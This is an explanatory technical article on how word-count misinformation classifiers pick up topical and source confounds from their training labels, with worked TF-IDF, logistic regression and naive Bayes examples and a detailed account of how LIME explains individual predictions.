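# Topical confounds in word-count misinformation classifiers, and how LIME reveals them

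## Word-count classifiers and the labels they learn from

A misinformation classifier is a program that estimates whether a text's content is false. Researchers build one by collecting articles or claims already labeled true or false and fitting a statistical model to reproduce the labels. The simplest models use only word counts. They train in seconds, and on some public news collections they label more than 90% of articles correctly.

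A word-count classifier can score well without detecting whether articles are true. Suppose that most of the false articles in a collection are about vaccines and most of the true ones are about trade talks. The word "vaccine" then predicts the label well, and a model that has learned only this will score well on other articles from the same collection but misclassify an accurate article about vaccines. Analysts can look for this fault in the model's word weights or with LIME, which explains individual predictions by showing which words most influenced them.

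### From a text to a vector

A word-count classifier needs numerical input, so the first step turns each text into a list of counts. *Feature extraction*, the guide to text processing in the popular Python library scikit-learn, describes how the software splits each text into words, gives every distinct word in the training collection its own column, and records how often each word occurs. The result, called a bag of words, keeps the counts and discards the word order. Most of a text's counts are zero, because a collection of 10,000 short documents may contain 100,000 distinct words, of which each document uses a few hundred.

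Because word counts discard word order, two sentences that make opposite claims can get the same vector. "The vaccine is safe, not dangerous" and "the vaccine is dangerous, not safe" do, since they contain the same words the same number of times. Counting pairs of neighbouring words as well captures a little of the order. Words that never occurred in the training texts have no column, so the software ignores them in new texts.

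Raw counts also give most weight to words such as "the", which occur everywhere and distinguish nothing. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) corrects for this by multiplying each count by a factor that grows as the word gets rarer in the collection. In the smoothed version that scikit-learn uses by default, the factor for a word t is

idf(t) = ln( (1 + n) / (1 + df(t)) ) + 1

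where n is the number of texts in the collection and df(t) is the number that contain t. The software then divides every entry by the Euclidean length of the whole vector, the square root of the sum of squared entries, so that long articles do not get larger numbers merely for being long.

The calculation below uses the sentence "The senator said the vaccine works" and the number of articles containing each word in an imaginary collection of 999.

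| Word | Count in sentence | Articles containing it | idf | Count × idf | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 999 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 0.263 |
| said | 1 | 499 | 1.693 | 1.693 | 0.223 |
| works | 1 | 99 | 3.303 | 3.303 | 0.434 |
| senator | 1 | 49 | 3.996 | 3.996 | 0.525 |
| vaccine | 1 | 19 | 4.912 | 4.912 | 0.646 |

The length of the unnormalised vector is 7.607, and dividing by it gives the last column. "Vaccine" occurs once and "the" twice, yet the entry for "vaccine" is about two and a half times as large. Engineers first developed this weighting for search engines, to identify what a document is about. It therefore tends to favour words that show a text's subject, such as names, places, diseases and events, which makes it better suited to sorting articles by subject than to judging whether they are true.

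### From a vector to a probability

Logistic regression is the usual model to put on top. It holds one weight for every word in the vocabulary, plus a constant b. To score a text it multiplies each entry of the vector by the weight for that word, adds up the products and the constant, and squeezes the total z into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(false) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

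Training selects the weights that make the known labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights. Suppose that a trained model gives "vaccine" a weight of 2, "senator" 1, "said" −1.5, and the other two words 0, and has a constant of −0.5. The example sentence scores 1.291 + 0.525 − 0.334 − 0.5, or about 0.98, which corresponds to a 73% probability of being false. More than two thirds of the positive evidence comes from the word "vaccine", and the score doesn't depend on whether the vaccine works.

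### Where the labels come from

Nobody can automatically check at scale whether text is true, so dataset builders use existing human judgments. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) sorts the existing datasets by whether experts judged a single claim, a whole article, or a publisher. Finer-grained labels cost far more but are more accurate, because an article can contain a dozen correct statements and one lie, and a publisher can put out thousands of articles of mixed quality.

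Labels for claims and articles mostly come from fact-checking organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes. Baissa, Fuoli and Grieve (2025), in *Veracity and register in fake news analysis*, point out that fact-checkers rarely investigate on the ground. Instead, they compare an item with reputable news reports and with official and scientific documents, so a "false" rating means that the item departed from the mainstream consensus of the day, not necessarily that it was untrue.

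Selection is the larger problem. Fact-checkers pick items that are popular, checkable and probably wrong, so dataset builders have many false articles and few true ones. Verhoeven and colleagues report that builders commonly fill the true class with articles from a handful of mainstream outlets. The two classes then differ in publisher and usually in subject, as well as in accuracy. Gathering the two classes in different months also links label to subject, because each month has different news events. In other datasets, volunteers made the false stories by rewriting true ones, so a model can learn to distinguish the volunteers' prose from the journalists'.

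An outlet-level label gives every article from an outlet the same verdict, based on the outlet's reputation. This is by far the easiest way to label a large collection. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019), a widely used news dataset, contains 713,534 articles from 194 outlets, so each outlet's rating covers an average of about 3,700 articles. Its successor, *NELA-GT-2022* (2022), takes its ratings from one website, Media Bias/Fact Check, and recommends that researchers compare several sources of labels where possible.

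Such labels are wrong about individual articles more often in some fields than in others. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Daily Mail story from September 2018 about Roy Moore, a failed Senate candidate, suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The story was sound and close to what the BBC ran that day, but it is labeled "unreliable" because its publisher is. The *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) gives a broader estimate. It uses automatic methods to match medical articles with fact-checked claims and to predict whether each article supports the claim. Among the matches from unreliable sources, 22% put the article on the false side of a claim and 17% on the true side. For reliable sources, the figures were 17% and 20%. The remaining matches fell on neither side. The predictions contain errors, and people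 tend to fact-check doubtful claims, so these are not rates for medical news at large. Still, in this dataset, an outlet's reputation is a rather weak indicator of whether an individual article is accurate.

### Topical confounds, source confounds and real style

A topical confound is a link between subject matter and label in a dataset that lets a model predict the label without assessing whether the content is true. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, tested for such links by training a model on only the 40 most frequent words of each dataset, after removing function words like "the". They flagged twelve datasets, six of short claims and six of longer texts, in which those words predicted the label far better than chance. In one, the tweet dataset TruthSeeker2023, nearly every tweet that mentions a politician has the label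 "false", as do those with "vaccines" or "michigan", while tweets with "marijuana" or "wealth" always have the label "true".

A source confound is the same fault, except that the label is linked to the publisher's identity or house style. The classifier may rely on a newspaper's name, the phrase it puts under photographs, or its habit of writing "said" after every quotation. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) observes that stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, is well suited to identifying a text's source. If all the false articles come from one set of publishers and all the true ones from another, identifying the source is enough to get the label right. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, argues that more data or a stronger model cannot fix this. Unless the training data includes both true and false articles from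 the same publisher, a rule about publishers fits it as well as a rule about truth, and the classifier learns whichever is easier.

The two confounds often occur together because publishers specialise in certain subjects. They still need different checks, since removing a publisher's name doesn't change which subjects it covers.

There is some evidence that a distinct style accompanies falsehood, and neither of these should be confused with it. In *The Language of Fake News*, Grieve and Woodfield (2023) studied Jayson Blair, a New York Times reporter who fabricated stories, which kept the author and newspaper constant. According to the University of Birmingham's *How to spot fake news through journalists’ use of language*, they examined 64 of his articles, 36 of them fake, and found 28 differences in style. Blair packed less information into the fake articles and wrote them with less conviction.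 A classifier that relied on such traits would be using a symptom of deception, which is much better than using an article's subject.

Grieve himself said that the signals apply directly only to Blair. Baissa and colleagues add that falsehood alone gives no reason to write differently, because a reporter who makes an honest mistake writes as usual. In their view, only an intention to deceive or to challenge the accepted account could change the prose. *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics* (Francis, 2024) compared economy, entertainment, health, science and sports news and found that the linguistic differences between credible and deceptive articles vary by topic. A trait that marks deception in health news may therefore be misleading in sports news.

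Separating the influences requires a carefully collected corpus. Baissa and colleagues paired 137 fake articles on climate change, vaccination and COVID-19 with equal numbers of articles on the same subjects from broadsheets, tabloids, news websites and blogs. In such a corpus, the word "vaccine" does not predict whether an article is fake. But the corpus is tiny by the standards of machine learning, so most classifiers train on less carefully matched data.

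### Splits and scores

Developers fit a model on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest, and how they divide the data determines which shortcuts the test can expose.

- A random split ignores topic, source and date, so the same subjects and publishers turn up on both sides. It is the usual choice, and a confounded model passes it easily.
- A topic-disjoint split keeps the test topics out of training. Verhoeven and colleagues, for instance, group articles into topics by software and reserve the smallest topics, about a fifth of all articles, for the test.
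- A source-disjoint split keeps the test publishers out of training. Zhou and colleagues assign whole websites to the training or the test side first and only then add their articles.

Studies of these classifiers often report accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Accuracy is the share of texts that the model labels correctly. It means little unless the reader knows how common each label is, because a program that always answers "true" reaches 90% accuracy when 90% of the articles are true. Precision is the share of texts flagged as false that carry that label in the data, and recall is the share of all false texts that the model flags. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

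Two further scores measure how well the model ranks texts, without a cut-off between true and false. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen false text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each false text, going down the ranking from the most suspicious text. A random ranking scores roughly the share of false texts in the data, which makes average precision the more informative of the two when false texts are rare. All of these scores measure agreement with the labels, so any problem with the labels also affects the scores.

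### What the text alone cannot settle

A data split can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, but it can't supply the evidence needed to check a claim. Whether a senator said something, or a drug cured anyone, depends on events outside the article. *Authentic Language in Fake News*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, notes that true and false statements use the same vocabulary and grammar. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (2017) lists what checking would require, beginning with software to extract factual statements and match them against a store of knowledge. A word-count classifier does none of this, and Verma accepts that such a pipeline "cannot in principle verify a claim".

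Thibault and colleagues had eight experts and an AI system judge samples from 29 datasets of claims. All nine agreed that at least half of the claims cannot be validly assessed without searching for evidence. Some are too vague to assess even with a search, such as "The senator said the earth is flat" with no hint of which senator. The researchers warn that a test made up largely of such items may rank models by how well they find shortcuts. Longer texts did better because they supply more context, but a reader still needs outside knowledge to use it.

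Word-count models are still used in 2026, partly because they need little computation and are hard to beat on the usual tests. Verma turned 27,177 articles into TF-IDF vectors in about 12 seconds on a laptop processor and fitted a logistic regression in less than half a second. *Fake News Theories* (2026) reports that a TF-IDF baseline reached a ROC-AUC of 0.955 and outperformed a model with features drawn from social science, but acknowledges that the baseline's performance may come from words, topics and names specific to the dataset.

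Word-count classifiers are now better used to check datasets for bias. Zhou and colleagues advise anyone who publishes a dataset to train a bag-of-words model on it, look at the words it weights most heavily, and compare its score with that of the strongest model available. A small gap between the scores, along with heavily weighted words that make no sense as evidence for the label, suggests that the dataset is biased. Researchers also use this test outside news. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) reports that TF-IDF with logistic regression classified a corpus of sensitive and non-sensitive documents almost perfectly, but its score fell substantially after the researchers removed leftover classification markings.

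A high score from a probe does not show what kind of signal the words carry, so it is a reason to look further. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) found two collections of abstracts that TF-IDF separated almost perfectly, at 0.99 or above, although their formatting revealed almost nothing. The study treats traces of how a dataset was assembled as spurious and differences in style as legitimate evidence. This distinction is harder to make for misinformation, because a difference in style may come from the publisher as easily as from the lie, and someone has to look at the words to tell which.

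## How a link between topic and label becomes a word weight

An invented example shows how a topical confound gets into a model. Suppose there are 1,000 articles, half of them false. The word "vaccine" appears in 400 of the false articles and 100 of the true ones, and all the other articles are about football. So 80% of the vaccine articles are false, compared with 20% of the football articles. The word "shocking", which represents a real difference in style, appears in 30% of false articles and 15% of true ones on both topics.

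### From counts to weights

Naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers, treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It divides the word's frequency in false articles by its frequency in true articles and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio. Adding these logarithms for all the words in an article gives the log-odds that the article is false. The sum starts from zero here because the two classes are the same size.

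- "Vaccine" present: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.386
- "Vaccine" absent: ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.386
- "Shocking" present: ln(0.30 / 0.15) = 0.693
- "Shocking" absent: ln(0.70 / 0.85) = −0.194

A true vaccine article without "shocking" scores 1.386 − 0.194 = 1.192, which the logistic function turns into a 0.767 probability of being false. A false football article with "shocking" scores −1.386 + 0.693 = −0.693, which gives a probability of 0.333. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the classifier misclassifies both articles.

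| Article | False | True | Log-odds | Probability of being false | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, with "shocking" | 120 | 15 | 2.079 | 0.889 | false |
| Vaccine, without | 280 | 85 | 1.192 | 0.767 | false |
| Football, with "shocking" | 30 | 60 | −0.693 | 0.333 | true |
| Football, without | 70 | 340 | −1.580 | 0.171 | true |

These probabilities match the collection exactly. Of the 365 vaccine articles without "shocking", 280 are false, which is 76.7%. Logistic regression without a penalty, with one column for each word's presence, gives the same probabilities. It represents the link between topic and label as a weight of 2.773 for "vaccine", alongside a weight of 0.887 for "shocking" and a constant of −1.580.

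Real datasets also produce such weights. In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) used a log-odds score to find the words most strongly associated with each native language in English posts on Reddit. The list for Swedish speakers began with "sweden", "swedish" and "swedes".

In the invented example, "shocking" changes the probability but never the verdict, because 0.693 is smaller than 1.386. It could change the verdict only if fewer than two thirds of the vaccine articles were false. The classifier therefore gives the same verdicts as the rule "vaccine means false, football means true", and its accuracy depends entirely on how topic and label are paired in the test articles. A rule that uses only "shocking" correctly labels 30% of the false articles and 85% of the true ones, so it is right 57.5% of the time regardless of topic.

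| Test articles | Share of vaccine articles that are false | Trained classifier | "Shocking" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 80% | 80% | 57.5% |
| Both topics half false | 50% | 50% | 57.5% |
| Link reversed | 20% | 20% | 57.5% |

Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, ran this kind of comparison on real text. Their classifier used a person's tweets to predict whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confound. They varied the link between gender and city by choosing which of 6,000 users went into the training and test sets, without changing any labels or the overall share of each gender and city. In one experiment, where the link was strong in training and weak in testing, an ordinary classifier reached an F1 of 0.79, while a version that accounted for gender reached 0.85.

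### Why training prefers the topic

Logistic regression chooses its weights by minimising the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, averaged over all the training articles. A model that gives every article a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693. In the example, the best model that uses only "shocking" has a loss of 0.677, and the best that uses only the topic has a loss of 0.500, a reduction about twelve times as large. Using both words gives 0.490, so adding "shocking" to a model that already uses the topic reduces the loss only slightly. The loss depends only on labels and predicted probabilities, so any word that predicts the labels will get weight, regardless of why it predicts them.

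The topic weight also grows faster. When all weights are zero, a training step changes each word's weight in proportion to the difference between its counts in false and true articles. That difference is 300 for "vaccine" and 75 for "shocking", so the weight of "vaccine" initially grows four times as fast. This hardly matters for logistic regression, because training to convergence reaches the same weights however fast each one grows. It matters more for neural networks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that a spurious feature dominates the output early in training if it is common and strong enough.

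Collecting more articles in the same way doesn't help. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, model a biased collector who draws from a balanced pool and, on drawing an example that goes against the bias, throws it back with probability r. Applied to vaccine articles, this means throwing back some of the true ones, and the share of false articles among those kept is

P(false | "vaccine") = 1 / (2 − r)

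With r = 0.75 the share is 80%, as in the example. The formula does not include the number of articles, so a larger collection only gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading figure. The standard error of the observed share is about 1.8 percentage points with 500 vaccine articles and about 0.18 with 50,000. Gardner and colleagues also point out that a larger dataset makes even slight biases statistically detectable.

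Adding the missing kinds of articles helps. With 300 added true vaccine articles and 300 added false football articles, both topics would be half false, and the weight of "vaccine" would fall to zero. The classifier's accuracy on a random split would drop from 80% to 57.5%, so a developer who looked only at that score would probably conclude that the new articles had made the dataset worse.

### What TF-IDF and the penalty add

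Real classifiers use thousands of words, usually with TF-IDF values instead of simple presence and with a penalty on the sum of squared weights. TF-IDF gives more weight to rare words. In the example, "vaccine" occurs in half of the articles, so its idf is only 1.69, compared with 2.49 for "shocking". But if 40 of the vaccine articles name a particular manufacturer, that name has an idf of 4.20.

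Without a penalty, this scaling would make little difference, because a column with larger entries would get a smaller weight. But the penalty applies to the weight, not the entry. Ignoring the adjustment for article length, the manufacturer's name can therefore shift the score as far as "vaccine" does while incurring about a sixth of the penalty. Rare stylistic words also incur a smaller penalty, but many of the rare words in a news collection are topical, because they name people, places and companies.

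The penalty also spreads weight over words that occur together. Suppose nine other words, such as "dose" and "jab", appear in exactly the same articles as "vaccine". The predictions stay the same however the model divides the weight of 2.773 among the ten. Putting it all on one word gives a sum of squares of 7.69, while giving each word 0.277 reduces the sum to 0.77, so the penalty leads the model to divide the weight evenly. In a ranked list of weights, "shocking" could then come first, with about three times the weight of any vaccine word, even though the vaccine words together determine every verdict. An analyst who reads weights one word at a time, or reads LIME's list for one article, can therefore underestimate a topic's effect.

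Developers still have good reason to use a penalty. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) notes that when the classes in a logistic regression are perfectly separable, some of the best-fitting weights are infinite, and that even a small penalty solves this problem. A clinic's name that appears in three false articles and no true ones causes the same problem, because raising its weight always improves the fit a little.

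Still, the penalty can make a confound worse. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study a linear model with two groups of inputs. The label depends only on the core inputs, such as a boat, but the spurious inputs, such as a blue background, are correlated with the core ones. To measure reliance on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object, keep the background, and check how closely the output still follows the original label. This reliance is zero on average without a penalty, but adding one shifts some weight to the background. The penalty that gives the lowest error on new data of the same kind lies in a range where a larger penalty increases the reliance, so developers who tune the penalty on a random split may make the model rely more on the confound. Word-count classifiers are in a worse position than this model,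 which has the core inputs, because a bag of words has no column for whether the article is true.

### When no objective can separate two rules

So far the collection has included 100 true vaccine articles and 100 false football articles. Without them, all 400 false articles are about vaccines and all 400 true ones are about football. A rule that flags vaccine articles then gives the same verdict on every article in the collection as an ideal rule that flags false articles. A training objective is calculated from the labels and the verdicts or probabilities, so any objective, including the log loss, has the same value for both rules, whatever the size of the model. A penalty or some other preference for simple rules can break the tie, but it favours the rule that is simpler to express, and counting one word is much simpler than checking facts. This is Verma's identifiability argument about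 publishers, applied to topics.

A few counterexamples remove the exact tie, but a developer still can't tell from them which link will last. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *ZIN* with two yes-or-no features. Across the dataset, feature A agrees with the label 75% of the time and feature B 85% of the time. In one possible case, A is dependable, at 75% everywhere, while B's agreement is 80% in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In the other case, B is dependable, at 85% everywhere, while A's agreement is 80% in one half and 70% in the other. Once the halves are pooled, the two cases produce identical data, so no method that sees only the pooled inputs and labels can be right in both.

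They tested this on pictures of coloured handwritten digits. The label depended on shape in one version and on colour in the other, and in the test pictures the unreliable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training scored 14.5% when shape was reliable and 80.1% when colour was. A method that had to infer which half of the training data each picture came from scored 67.2% and 17.8%. Only a method that was given this information did reasonably well on both, scoring 66.4% and 84.7%. For news, the equivalent information is each article's date, publisher and topic, which dataset builders can often record easily.

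Deciding whether a link between a word and a label is spurious can require knowledge about the subject. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) gives the example of "the pizza was amazing" in a set of reviews where both "pizza" and "amazing" are associated with praise. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine ones who use "amazing" as a complaint. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the review positive, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. Gardner and colleagues are stricter. They argue that any link between a single word and the label is spurious in a test of language understanding, because context can overturn it. By that standard, a link between "shocking" and the misinformation label is as spurious as one between "vaccine" and that label. Eisenstein replies that almost every word will have some link with the label,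 so it is more useful to ask which links are likely to stop holding.

The invented example assumes an answer to that question by fixing the rates for "shocking" on both topics. Real style words are less reliable because, as Francis found, the signs of deception vary by topic.

### Whether topic is legitimate evidence

There is a serious case for letting the classifier use topic. If falsehood is more common on some subjects, an article's subject is evidence about whether it is false, and a classifier that ignores it loses useful information. In the example, 0.767 is the correct probability for a vaccine article without the word "shocking". An editor with time to check 100 articles would find more false ones by starting with those about vaccines. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) gives the argument some theoretical support. It separates features that have no bearing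 on the label from features on which the label partly depends, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks.

The argument holds only if the link exists in the world and not only in the dataset. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates the difference with pictures of birds. Waterbirds tend to appear against water in real life, while a signature on most of the waterbird pictures comes from how someone gathered them. A model can use either as a shortcut. Misinformation datasets contain many links like the signature, because of how fact-checkers and dataset builders select articles. If 80% of the vaccine articles in such a dataset are false, that is weak evidence of the share that are false in circulation.

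Even a real base rate helps only while the mix of topics and labels stays the same. If accurate reporting increased until half of the vaccine articles were true, the correct probability that one without "shocking" is false would fall to 0.452, but the classifier would still give 0.767. *Generalizing to the Future* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) reports large changes of this kind in posts from the Chinese platform Weibo.

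| Name in the post | Fake, 2010–2017 | Fake, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 3% of 29 posts | 67% of 144 posts |
| Lionel Messi | 0% of 8 posts | 89% of 95 posts |
| Hong Kong | 73% of 212 posts | 27% of 59 posts |
| Nanjing | 69% of 158 posts | 8% of 51 posts |
| Apple | 62% of 66 posts | 74% of 86 posts |

The early figures for Trump and Messi are based on very few posts, and some of the change may come from how the researchers' sources collected the data. But the figures for Hong Kong and Nanjing are based on more posts, and they reversed too. Apple's figure stayed roughly the same, so some base rates do last for a while, but a developer can't tell which ones will from the training years alone.

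The classifier's errors also depend on topic. On the random split, it wrongly flags all 100 true articles about vaccines but none of the 400 about football, for an overall false positive rate of 20%. It also misses all 100 false football articles. Verma notes that a false positive suppresses a legitimate article, and here every such article is about vaccines, the subject on which readers most need accurate writing.

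The base rate also doesn't help to choose between two articles on the same topic. The classifier's ROC-AUC is 0.824 on the whole collection but only 0.575 within each topic, and the word "shocking" accounts for all of the difference between 0.575 and chance (0.5). An editor could reasonably use the topic to decide which articles to check first, but needs evidence that differs between vaccine articles to decide which of them to take down.

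Removing the influence of a confound can lower a classifier's score. Landeiro and Culotta measured this loss in a second experiment, on classifying whether Twitter users smoked. When the link between gender and smoking was the same in training and testing, their most robust methods scored about five points lower than the best alternative. Developers have to weigh that loss against the chance that the link will change.

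## How LIME explains a prediction, and the newsgroup classifier it exposed

An analyst can read the weights of a logistic regression, but many classifiers don't have a single weight for each word. A random forest, for instance, averages the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, and the effect of one word depends on which other words the text contains. LIME works on any classifier that returns a probability, because it only submits texts and records the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method and used it on a text classifier that reached 94% accuracy for reasons mostly unrelated to its task.

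LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Each explanation is local because it covers only one text and altered copies of it. LIME is model-agnostic because it needs no access to the classifier's internal workings.

### Altered copies of one text

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes the procedure as the software implements it, and the LIME package documentation gives the default settings.

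1. List the distinct words in the text. Call their number d.
2. Draw a number s at random between 1 and d, choose s of the words at random, and delete them. Repeat this on the original text until there are 5,000 altered copies.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability that it returns.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more words the copy has lost.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probability from which words remain, and show the words with the largest coefficients. The default is ten words.

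Deleting a word removes all its occurrences, so if "vaccine" appears ten times in an article, each copy contains it either ten times or not at all. This suits a bag of words, which has only one column per word. The documentation recommends treating each occurrence separately only if the classifier uses word order, for example by counting pairs of neighbouring words.

The procedure is fast for word-count models. Ribeiro and colleagues explained each prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies. The time doesn't depend on the size of the training collection, which LIME never uses.

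### Weighting the copies and fitting the surrogate

Copies that have lost few words should count most, since the aim is to explain the original text. The weight of a copy that has lost s of d distinct words is

π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

The part that is squared, 1 − √(1 − s/d), is the cosine distance between the copy and the original. It depends on how many words are missing but not on which ones. The kernel width, ν, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The package multiplies distances by 100, so its default width of 25 corresponds to ν = 0.25 in the formula, which gives these weights:

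| Share of distinct words deleted | Weight of the copy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.02 |

Every value of s is equally likely, so the average copy lacks about half of the words, but it still has half the weight of an intact text. "Local" therefore includes texts that differ a good deal from the original.

The surrogate model is the linear model that LIME fits to these copies. Its coefficients are the values of β that minimise

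Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − β₁zᵢ₁ − … − β_d zᵢ_d)² + λ(β₁² + … + β_d²)

where yᵢ is the classifier's probability for copy i, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if that copy still contains word j and 0 if it doesn't. Each coefficient estimates how much the presence of a word adds to the probability. The last term is a penalty on squared coefficients, like the one that developers use when they train the classifier. The default for λ is 1, and Mardaoui and Garreau point out that a penalty of this size hardly matters with 5,000 copies and a few dozen distinct words.

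A list of several hundred coefficients would be of little use to a reader, so LIME limits the number of words. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the words with Lasso, a form of regression whose penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit the model on those words alone. By default, the package instead adds words to the model one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer. For more than six, it fits all the words once and keeps those with the highest weights. It also reports R², which measures how closely the surrogate matches the classifier on the altered copies. A low value means that a list of separate word effects describes the classifier's behavior poorly.

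### The vaccine article

In the invented collection of vaccine and football articles, the classifier gives a vaccine article without "shocking" a 0.767 probability of being false. Every altered copy that still contains "vaccine" also gets 0.767. Every copy without it gets 0.171, the same as a football article, because the other words have no weight. The equation

P(false) = 0.171 + 0.596 × (1 if "vaccine" remains, otherwise 0)

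therefore fits all 5,000 copies perfectly. LIME shows a coefficient of about 0.60 for "vaccine" and zero for everything else, at any kernel width. If the article is true, an analyst can see at once that the classifier flagged it for its subject.

When an article also contains "shocking", a linear equation no longer fits exactly, because the logistic function is curved. Deleting "vaccine" lowers the probability by 0.556 if "shocking" remains and by 0.596 if it has been deleted too. The coefficient for "vaccine" is a weighted average of these two drops. For a long article at the default width, it is about 0.57, and the coefficient for "shocking" is about 0.14.

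Suppose the training penalty has split the weight of "vaccine" equally between that word and "dose", which always appears with it. Deleting either word from the article without "shocking" lowers the probability from 0.767 to 0.452, and deleting both lowers it to 0.171. Each word then gets a coefficient of about 0.30. If ten vaccine words share the weight, each coefficient is only about 0.06, but they still add up to roughly 0.6. Analysts should therefore group the listed words by subject and add up each group's coefficients. They can check the total by deleting the whole group and running the classifier again.

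Deleting one word at a time, without fitting a surrogate, fails when two words can stand in for each other. Suppose a decision tree flags any article that contains "vaccine" or "dose", and an article contains both. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the prediction, so neither appears to matter. LIME also produces copies that lack both words, and at the default width it gives each word a coefficient of about 0.37 in a long text.

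Ribeiro and colleagues found the same weakness in a rival to LIME when they tested both on product reviews. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words each prediction relied on. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. The rival method, which deleted the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changed, recovered substantially fewer on the decision trees.

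### What LIME adds to a linear model

Mardaoui and Garreau worked out what LIME returns as the number of altered copies grows. For a model that only checks whether one particular word is present, the coefficient is 1 for that word and 0 for all others. They also proved that the explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Together these results give the coefficient of 0.596 for "vaccine", since the classifier's output for that article is a constant, plus 0.596 if that word is present.

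Their result for linear TF-IDF models matters most here. Let wⱼ be the model's weight for word j, and xⱼ the word's TF-IDF value in the text. For a very wide kernel and a text with many distinct words, none of which dominates the vector, the LIME coefficient is

βⱼ ≈ 1.36 × wⱼ × xⱼ

The constant comes from the normalisation step in TF-IDF. When LIME deletes other words, the vector gets shorter, and dividing by the smaller length makes the remaining entries larger. Copies that keep a given word lose, on average, about a third of the vector's squared length, so the word's entry grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − 1/3), or about 1.22. Copies that keep two given words lose a quarter on average, which gives a factor of about 1.15. The least-squares solution combines these factors as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36. Without normalisation, both factors and the constant would be 1.

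Mardaoui and Garreau derived the formula for an infinitely wide kernel, but it also matched 100 runs of LIME at the default width on a Yelp restaurant review. The constant is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect their order. For a linear model, then, anyone who has the model can get the same list as LIME without random sampling, by multiplying each word's weight by its prominence in the text.

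The formula applies to a model whose output is the weighted sum itself. Logistic regression converts that sum into a probability, and LIME explains the probability, so the formula matches LIME's weights less closely. The conversion also makes words look unimportant when the classifier is very confident about a text. If a text has a score of 5, removing a word that contributes 1.386 lowers the probability only from 0.993 to 0.974. In the vaccine article with "dose", losing the same contribution lowers it from 0.767 to 0.452.

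Developers can also multiply weights by TF-IDF values across a whole collection. scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* trains a linear model on posts from four online discussion groups, multiplies each weight by the word's average TF-IDF value in the training posts, and prints the top five words for each group. For the atheism group, they are "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech". Developers can find the clearly suspicious words "keith" and "caltech" this way without explanation software.

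In *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, a Data Skeptic podcast interview, Ribeiro conceded that people can inspect a linear model's weights but argued that they easily miss a bad pattern among the many valid ones in a large vocabulary. His point is fair for someone reading thousands of weights, but a ranking like scikit-learn's largely addresses it. For word-count classifiers with a linear model on top, the ranked weights are a better place to start, and LIME is then useful for showing which words decided a particular case. LIME is more useful for random forests and other models without one weight per word.

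### Weaknesses in the method

The kernel width can change an explanation, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one text, they found that the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 10 in the package's units but positive above 20, including at the default of 25. The documentation of ELI5, a library with its own version of LIME, also warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations.

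The sign of a word's coefficient can change with the kernel width. Suppose, hypothetically, that "hoax" lowers the predicted probability that a text is false by 0.10 if the text contains "debunked", because the text is then probably a fact-check, and raises it by 0.20 otherwise. A narrow kernel gives most weight to nearly intact copies, which usually still contain "debunked". A wide kernel gives more weight to copies without it. For a long article that contains both words, the coefficient of "hoax" is about −0.04 at a width of 10, +0.01 at the default width, and +0.05 for a very wide kernel. All three figures are valid, because they average the same two effects in different proportions. But a reader who sees only one of them may conclude that "hoax" always raises or always lowers the probability that an article is false.

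This problem arises only in a model where the effect of one word depends on another. In Mardaoui and Garreau's tests on a small decision tree, changing the width from 5 to 35 altered the coefficients slightly but kept their order. A developer can run LIME at two or three widths and distrust any coefficient whose sign changes.

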